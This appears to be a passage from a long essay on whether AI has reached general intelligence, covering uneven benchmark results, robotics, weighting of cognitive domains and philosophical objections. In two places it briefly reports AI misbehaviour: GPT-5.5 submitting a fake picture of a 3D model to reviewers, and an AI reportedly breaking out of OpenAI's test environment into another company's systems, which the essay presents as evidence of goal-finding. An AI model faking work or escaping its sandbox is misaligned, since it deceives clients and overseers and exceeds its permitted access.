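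*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in its November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general capability index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to identify the main findings.

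The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production, and the original freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). Human reviewers compare a system's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3 per cent.

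Better models were only one reason for that rise. The newer systems also included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which might score considerably higher.

Fable 5's 15.8 per cent is far below the 60 per cent success rate in the MIT study of short text-based tasks, which suggests that models are much weaker at completing a long commission than at its individual parts. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even the freelance projects are better defined than most jobs, so a high score on them would not mean that AI could automate a profession. Similarly, GPT-5.2 had equalled industry experts on GDPval by early 2026, but Epoch AI noted that AI's economic effects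 remained small.

### Robots

Current systems are probably still weakest at manual work, although they have recently improved very quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five benchmarks for systems that control robots. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Performance on tasks that need precision did not measurably improve in that year but has improved greatly since.

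Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. At least in robotics, this counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' view that the future belongs to specialized systems. It is also some of the best evidence so far for the continuity premise, because developers built these models mainly to work with text and computers.

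Robots are still slow, however, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80 per cent success rate is also low for a skilled trade. A robot that completed each step of a ten-step plumbing job with that probability would finish the job without a mistake about 11 per cent of the time. A plumber also works in a different kitchen every day, often with old, badly installed pipes, whereas a benchmark repeats the same tasks.

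### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

A small experiment shows how training data can produce this kind of unevenness. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An ordinary algorithm solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each solution as a row of 16 symbols for the starting board, followed by the number of each tile in the order it moved. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these sequences, just as larger models learn to predict the next word.

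Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 new random boards, and it solved all but two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements. But when he gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then lost by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities of over 97 per cent.

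Only about one in three million random boards is easy, meaning within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would contain a third of an easy board on average. Every solution in the training data ended with a final move into place, so the model had trained on a million such moves, but always after a long series of other moves and never at the start.

People learn the easy cases first, so anyone who can solve the hardest boards can also solve the easiest. We can't assume this of Bhatia's model, because its performance depends on what was common in its training data. Adding easy boards to the data would probably fix its failures on them, but someone would have to notice those failures first.

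Large models train on far more varied material and have fewer gaps of this kind, but they still have some. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition.

### Rewards, perception and memory

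Abilities are also uneven because training by trial and error requires a quick and reliable way to mark each attempt. Proof-checking programs do this for mathematics, but nobody has a comparable program for animations or architects' drawings.

Using a second model to grade the work does not yet solve the problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried this on the freelance projects, the AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, according to Xinzhiyuan. If a developer had trained the model on their verdicts, about two in three rewards would have gone to work that a client would reject. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape, and rewarding that submission would have taught GPT-5.5 to fake more pictures.

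The same difference appears in the Epoch AI test, where models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgement. Given many examples of the organisation's style, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

Visual errors seem to have a different cause, because extra reasoning does little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. The model probably loses details when it converts a picture into the numbers it works with. If it misses a mug half hidden behind another, thinking for longer will not help it count that mug. Models also learn little about such details from text, since people rarely write down how many of the mugs in a photograph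 are steaming.

Models also learn little from doing a job. Training sets a model's internal values, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything the model learns during a task must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills, the software around the model usually replaces the earlier material with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out important details, such as why an attempt to fix a program failed, so it gave Astra an experimental way to keep notes from one window to the next and to search the earlier text.

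Notes help a model remember what happened, but using them to improve is harder. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models can learn from experience, and reported that they struggled. In long jobs, the ability to learn can matter more than initial skill. A nurse who was excellent on her first day but never got to know the ward would eventually fall behind an average colleague who did.

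### Ten domains in one number

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues proposed a way to summarise these strengths and weaknesses in *A Definition of AGI*. They compared AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted cognitive domains, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage.

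Giving every domain the same weight looks neutral, but it is still a choice, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented systems, each with scores in three domains:

| | Mathematics | Vision | Memory | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 50 | 62 | 64 |

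System B leads if the domains count equally, but System A leads if mathematics gets more than about 47 per cent of the weight and vision and memory share the rest.

Real rankings can reverse in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A programmer and a mathematician could therefore accept the same scores and still disagree about which model is more capable.

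Some tests weight one subject more heavily than their names suggest. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Conversation (2026). An average can also hide a complete failure. GPT-5's average of 57 per cent, for example, includes a zero for memory.

### Against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single correct set of weights. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them all. If one formula gave a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula would give a very different score.

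Their argument builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that most adults find basic, such as counting. She rejects the usual picture in which AI moves from narrow ability to human-level ability and then to superintelligence. A chatbot would have to get worse at many things to resemble an ordinary person, so AI may surpass people without first becoming like them.

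Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", and Mitchell has described AI to Quanta Magazine as an "alien intelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers, programs that label pictures, to argue that odd errors don't prove a lack of general intelligence. A change to a picture that people can't see can make a classifier label it absurdly. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers make such errors by responding consistently to real patterns that are invisible to people. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence.

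The lesson for enthusiasts is that a brilliant result, such as a high IQ test score, does not prove broad ability either. Bhatia's model illustrates both mistakes, because it would seem unable to play at all if judged only by the one-move board and would seem to have mastered the game if judged only by the random boards.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that summarizing a system's abilities in a single number loses a great deal of information if those abilities are only weakly correlated. Among language models the correlations are strong, so the objection is weaker when the number is used only to compare these models with one another. A single number is much less useful for comparing models with people, because the tasks that are difficult for people differ from those that are difficult for models.

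The domain-by-domain argument requires a system to reach the human level in each domain separately. It does not need a single scale, because a system that met this requirement would equal or exceed people however the domains were weighted. Silly errors therefore matter more to this argument than to the question of whether a system is broadly intelligent. A model that always miscounts partly hidden objects may be very intelligent, but it does not yet match people at everything.

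Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. If they are right, AI could keep improving in most domains for decades without ever matching people in the last few.

### Are the weakest scores rising fastest?

Others think the remaining gaps are changing and shrinking. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or made-up facts, which makes it harder to describe. Kelly and colleagues' results show that simple visual errors still occur but have become much rarer.

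OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, allow a rough test of whether weak areas are catching up. The last column gives the share of the distance to a perfect score that the newer model covered:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |
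| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |

The two lowest scores gained the most points, which supports the view that the gaps are closing. But the scores in genetics and the life sciences barely moved, despite having plenty of room to rise. If every new model covered the same share of the remaining distance as Astra did, AutomationBench would pass 95 per cent after eight more models, and GeneBench Pro after 35. Progress is rarely so regular, so this is only a rough estimate of how long the slowest domains could take.

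Humanity's First Exam provides better evidence, because most of these models came out before Google published the questions and so could not have been trained on them. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the strict score rose from 30.5 to 62.4 per cent on visual questions and from 70.8 to 83.3 per cent on mathematical and symbolic ones, which narrowed the gap from 40 points to 21. For OpenAI's models, the gap fell from 19 points with GPT-6 Astra to 8 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

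Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, since a score already close to 100 per cent can't rise much further. Counting failures gives a different result for OpenAI's models. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, visual failures fell by 62 per cent and mathematical ones by 77 per cent, so by this measure mathematics, the stronger area, was still improving faster. For Anthropic's models, failures fell by about the same proportion in both areas.

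Some weaknesses have disappeared quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, rose even faster. Progress on office work has varied more by developer. If Epoch AI's October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points while OpenAI's stayed at 65 per cent.

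The way researchers choose tests makes the remaining gaps look more permanent than they are. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, and Epoch AI dropped a task from its test once Fable 5.1 could produce acceptable basic charts. As long as researchers keep replacing solved tasks with unsolved ones, some scores will always be low, even if every gap soon closes.

Developers' attention to published tests can inflate scores on them. Mercor wrote new tasks of the same kind as those in GDPval, and Claude Opus 5's score fell from 85.6 per cent on the originals to 62.9 per cent on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the originals, at 78.6 per cent, but higher on the extended version, at 65.3 per cent. Harder tasks could explain the lower scores but not the reversed ranking. Opus 5 may have gained more from training on material that resembled the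 originals, in which case some of its apparent progress would not carry over to other work.

Gaps that nobody has thought to test for are the hardest to assess. Bhatia found his model's blind spot only because he deliberately tried an easy board. He calculated that at one random board per second, it would have taken about eight thousand years to find one that defeated the model.

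## Has general intelligence already been reached?

Some researchers hold that machines have already matched people in enough domains to count as generally intelligent. The best-known case for this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February. Seven months later, OpenAI's president declared an "AGI era".

### Judging machines as we judge people

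Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that some cases are clear. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it although it is superhuman at arithmetic. Their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand things, and we instead infer it from what they say and which problems they solve. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

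Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another group of researchers found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is irrelevant because hardly any people reach it.

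Chen and colleagues require only the breadth of one person, whereas the domain-by-domain argument requires machines to match people in every domain. Suppose there are 100 domains and an ordinary adult is competent in 60 of them. A system that is competent in 80 is broader than she is, but some people still do better than the system in the other 20. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that general intelligence is here, even if machines don't yet match people in every domain.

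A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued that comparing a model with one person is too generous to the model, because no person has its memory, data or energy supply. He likened it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. He would rather compare a machine with a person who uses the same amount of energy and space. That would measure efficiency well, but a hospital checking whether a machine can read its scans needs to know what the machine can do with the resources it has.

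### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that the definition fails immediately, because a big enough table of stored answers could do any task that people do through a keyboard. Ned Block introduced the original version of this thought experiment in 1981. Programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends back the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but it only looks things up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

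Nobody could build this machine, because if a judge could choose from a billion sensible messages at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would require 10⁹⁰ stored replies, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it is beside the point, because the table shows that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour. That leaves open how big such a system has to be, and he says language models prove it can be quite small.

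That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he is supposed to show. The size of the table also matters more than he allows. If behaviour is evidence of intelligence and doesn't define it, then the table is one possible explanation of a model's good answers, and we can rule it out. A model that fits in a data centre and responds sensibly to conversations nobody has had before must be working out its replies from something far more compact than a list. So Maudlin has a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but a much weaker one to inferring it from behaviour.

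The domain-by-domain argument avoids the objection altogether because its conclusion is about performance. Maudlin himself says that the table's output would be fine.

### How a machine was made

Maudlin's other objection is harder to answer. He describes inferring intelligence from behaviour as an inference to the best explanation, which should take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper in a grocery can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she knew that many people had worked hard to make objects that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, while a large team of engineers built the language model. Maudlin says it isn't bias to ask for more evidence of intelligence from the model than from a person.

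He is right about this, and the difference can be large. Suppose that a student who understands a subject gets a hard question right 90 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't gets it right 10 per cent of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the student understands by 9. A model that may have trained on the same question might get it right 60 per cent of the time without understanding the subject, so a correct answer would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

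But this discount is much smaller for an unsolved problem, or a game that nobody outside the testing organisation has played, than for questions whose answers a model could have picked up in training. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him, and he replied that output alone never could. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro criticises this kind of response, which concedes the performance but denies that it is evidence, and argues that people have responded the same way to humans from groups they looked down on.

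Maudlin could still accept evidence about a model's inner workings, and there is now some. A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion pointed to "induction heads", parts of a language model that researchers at Anthropic identified. When a word recurs in a text, these parts find its earlier appearance and make the word that followed it more likely to come next, even if the pattern is new to the model. The contributor thought it a stretch to call this filling gaps between memorised examples, although he also doubted that models had reached the human level.

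There is also evidence against the claim that general intelligence has been reached. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material included warnings of uncertainty.

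This finding is useful because it identifies a specific domain, judging how much to trust weak evidence, in which the models tested were worse than people. It doesn't show that we have to look beyond behaviour, because the difference was visible in what the models did. Some of the paper's other evidence is out of date. It plays down AI's mathematical results on the grounds that some of the problems were obscure and that the proofs recombined known techniques, but the Navier-Stokes problem is well known.

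### Does the definition change along the way?

Chen and colleagues argue that it is an anthropocentric bias to say general intelligence requires a body, as critics often do. People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes moving. The radio alien might be intelligent, but if it has no motor control, it lacks some of the abilities the definition seems to require. Will Conner, another commenter, added that Hawking had a human body all his life, which makes him a poor comparison for a system that never had one.

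Chen and colleagues can answer that their definition covers only *cognitive* tasks, and only *almost* all of them. People also lack some motor abilities, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms, and are no less generally intelligent for it. If planning an operation is cognitive and holding the scalpel steady is not, then Chen and colleagues have not changed their definition.

This reply is consistent, but it narrows the conclusion. Surgery, plumbing and childcare all combine thought with movement, often so closely that the two are hard to separate. A system that couldn't do any of these jobs could still have general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense. It would then fall short of the domain-by-domain argument's conclusion, unless that conclusion is also limited to cognitive work.

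Whether a machine needs a body to *learn* about the physical world is a separate question that experiments can answer. Hawking's case provides little evidence because he moved about normally until early adulthood. The robot benchmarks provide stronger evidence, since language models trained mainly on text and computer work now lead a ranking of systems that control robots.

### Goals, transfer and slow learning

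Conner's main objection is that a generally intelligent system should be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. If so, he suggests, language models may be incapable of general intelligence even in principle. Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals as people do, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts them. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered accurately whenever asked. Conner wrote that he would ask a student who gave this answer for much more detail and argument. He also objected more specifically that the radio alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, which could also be true of the oracle.

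On goals, Chen and colleagues have a better reply than the oracle. A hospital could give a model a standing instruction to look after a ward, similar to a nurse's employment contract. Noticing that a patient has stopped eating, and deciding what to do about it, would then be part of the task. People in most jobs also work towards ends somebody else chose, and employers value their ability to find the smaller goals along the way. Models have some of this ability. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman acknowledged that an AI had found "very creative" ways out of OpenAI's test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is much less clear how reliably models choose useful goals over weeks of loosely defined work.

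Whether models can transfer knowledge between domains is also an empirical question. In a controlled experiment, training a model in mathematics improved its programming, though the effect depended on the training method. Astra also played the ARC-AGI-3 games very well, and players of those games aren't told the rules or the aim. These results count against the idea that transfer is impossible for models in principle, though they don't show that models transfer knowledge as well as people do.

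Chen and colleagues' reply about learning is weaker. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good as one who took one year. This is true of chess, but a person who needed ten years for every new skill would learn only about five in a working life, and most people would hesitate to call that general. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that the gap between a baby and a model is so large that they must learn differently.

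A defender could say that training provides some of what people get from evolution and childhood, and that the fair measure is how fast a *trained* model learns something new. Models look much better on that measure, although they retain little of what they learn from one task to the next.

### One task that requires the others

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig reached this conclusion earlier, with a different argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, they wrote that AI models had already achieved the key property of generality. They compared the models of that year to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was already general even though later computers are far faster and more reliable.

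Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first large language models were general though barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. A language model trains on a single task, just as a chess program does, but he calls language an "AGI-complete" task because predicting words well requires so much other knowledge. A system that masters language has the basis for an open-ended range of other tasks.

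If he is right, the abilities arrive together in a single system, so nobody needs to match people in one domain after another and then combine the results. His argument therefore doesn't need the combination premise. It also doesn't depend on how human minds work. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in models.

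Critics often object that a language model is "just" a next-word predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that this claim needs further justification. Developers trained the model by rewarding next-word prediction, but a system can learn a great deal from a simple reward. Natural selection, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who can do mathematics.

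A more serious problem is that a model might predict text very well while lacking many human abilities, even if predicting it *perfectly* would require nearly all of them. Suppose some skill helps with one word in a million, and raises the probability of that word from one eighth to one half. By the formula developers use in training, this is an improvement of 2 bits on that word but only 0.000002 bits per word on average, so a model could lack the skill and still have an excellent score.

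Some skills hardly appear in text. Brian Leiter, a philosopher and law professor, wrote on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributed this to their training on written decisions, which leave out many of the considerations that actually influence judges. Training on more written decisions would not supply those considerations.

The comparison with ENIAC has a similar weakness. A general-purpose computer with enough time and storage can run any program that a later computer can, and Turing proved a precise version of this. Nobody has proved anything comparable about language models. There is no reason to think that a model from 2023, given unlimited time and the right prompt, could have done what the best models did in 2026. Unlike Deep Blue, it was general in the sense that users could ask it to attempt almost anything, but it could not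 do everything they asked.

Two early champions of AGI, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, told Musser that today's systems still fall short. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better after reading far less. That is a much higher standard than matching people. Goertzel had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. This doesn't count against AGI in the breadth sense, which only requires a machine to do what people can do, though he also said that it lacked a creative spark.

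### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked if this amounted to an official announcement of AGI, he replied that the label no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had told Stratechery that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

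Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model. The critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus also complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". A financial incentive wouldn't make Huang's claim false, but no one can check the claim without a definition. Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reports that Huang had already made the same announcement in March. If he was right then, AGI could not have arrived with Astra unless he meant something different by the term.

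OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's results on professional tasks were well short of that, and even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on any task in November.

The AGI Society published a review of both men's statements on 10 September. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the two oldest ideas in its comparison, the imitation game and a test of originality named after Ada Lovelace. Some other tests require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

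The review also warns against treating the achievements of several systems as the abilities of one. Astra only helped to put the Navier-Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. Crediting it with the discovery would slightly change the claim, from "each of these things has been done by some OpenAI model" to "one OpenAI model can do them all". Crediting a newer model with the results of older ones is safer, since it can usually do what its predecessor could, but that is still an assumption until it is tested.

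A commenter on Leiter Reports doubted that "one system" means anything here. In his view, companies draw the lines between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with the same model, and nothing in the underlying electrical activity requires those lines. For the practical purposes of the domain-by-domain argument, abilities belong to one system if a user can hand over a job that needs several of them and get it back finished without moving the work between products.

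### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus had committed himself to a definite list before Astra existed. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet about the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them. In the order they listed them, the tasks fall into three groups:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
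| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check |

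Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the bet is fair only if Brundage has about a 91 per cent chance of winning. A panel of judges will decide the result. The ten tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they didn't say that fewer would prove its absence. Requiring eight would be a poor test of general intelligence, because almost nobody alive could pass. A system that did everything in the first two groups would have only six successes and would still need two from the last group. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The list also leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking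 in an unfamiliar kitchen, so even ten successes would not show that machines match people in every domain.

Marcus, one of the two bettors, wrote in his first comments on Astra that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted by gleem on a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*). The judges have not published a count. Several tasks now look close to being achieved. Models have learned unfamiliar games very quickly, and the Riemann proof is already in checkable code. But the bet's mathematical task is broader, because a later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The Navier-Stokes proof may be the nearest thing to a Nobel-calibre discovery, but the computing for it cost millions of dollars, more than the bet's suggested limit.

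### Disputes that evidence could settle

We can tell whether a disagreement is about facts or definitions by imagining that both sides have a complete record of everything a system can do. If they would then agree, they were arguing about facts.

| Dispute | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would a machine that looks up every reply be intelligent? | Definition | A decision about whether intelligence depends on how behaviour comes about |
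| Do motor tasks count towards general intelligence? | Definition | A decision about which tasks belong on the list |
| Must a machine match one person, or the best person in each domain? | Definition | A decision about the standard |
| Do models recognise when their evidence is weak? | Fact | Comparing people and current models on the same cases |
| Can models pursue a loosely defined job for months? | Fact | Giving them such jobs |
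| Has AI done eight of the ten tasks? | Mostly fact | The judges' ruling, once they decide what "Pulitzer-calibre" means |

The blog post *Turing cycles* treats Chen and colleagues' question as purely a matter of definition. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That is a fair account of the word "intelligence", but people who agree on a definition can still disagree about which abilities it includes.

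Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, made a factual claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Google's collection of easy questions suggests he is right, since even the best models still got a few of them wrong almost every time. A few such failures would refute the claim that a machine matches people at everything, but not the claim of Chen and colleagues, who say only "almost all".
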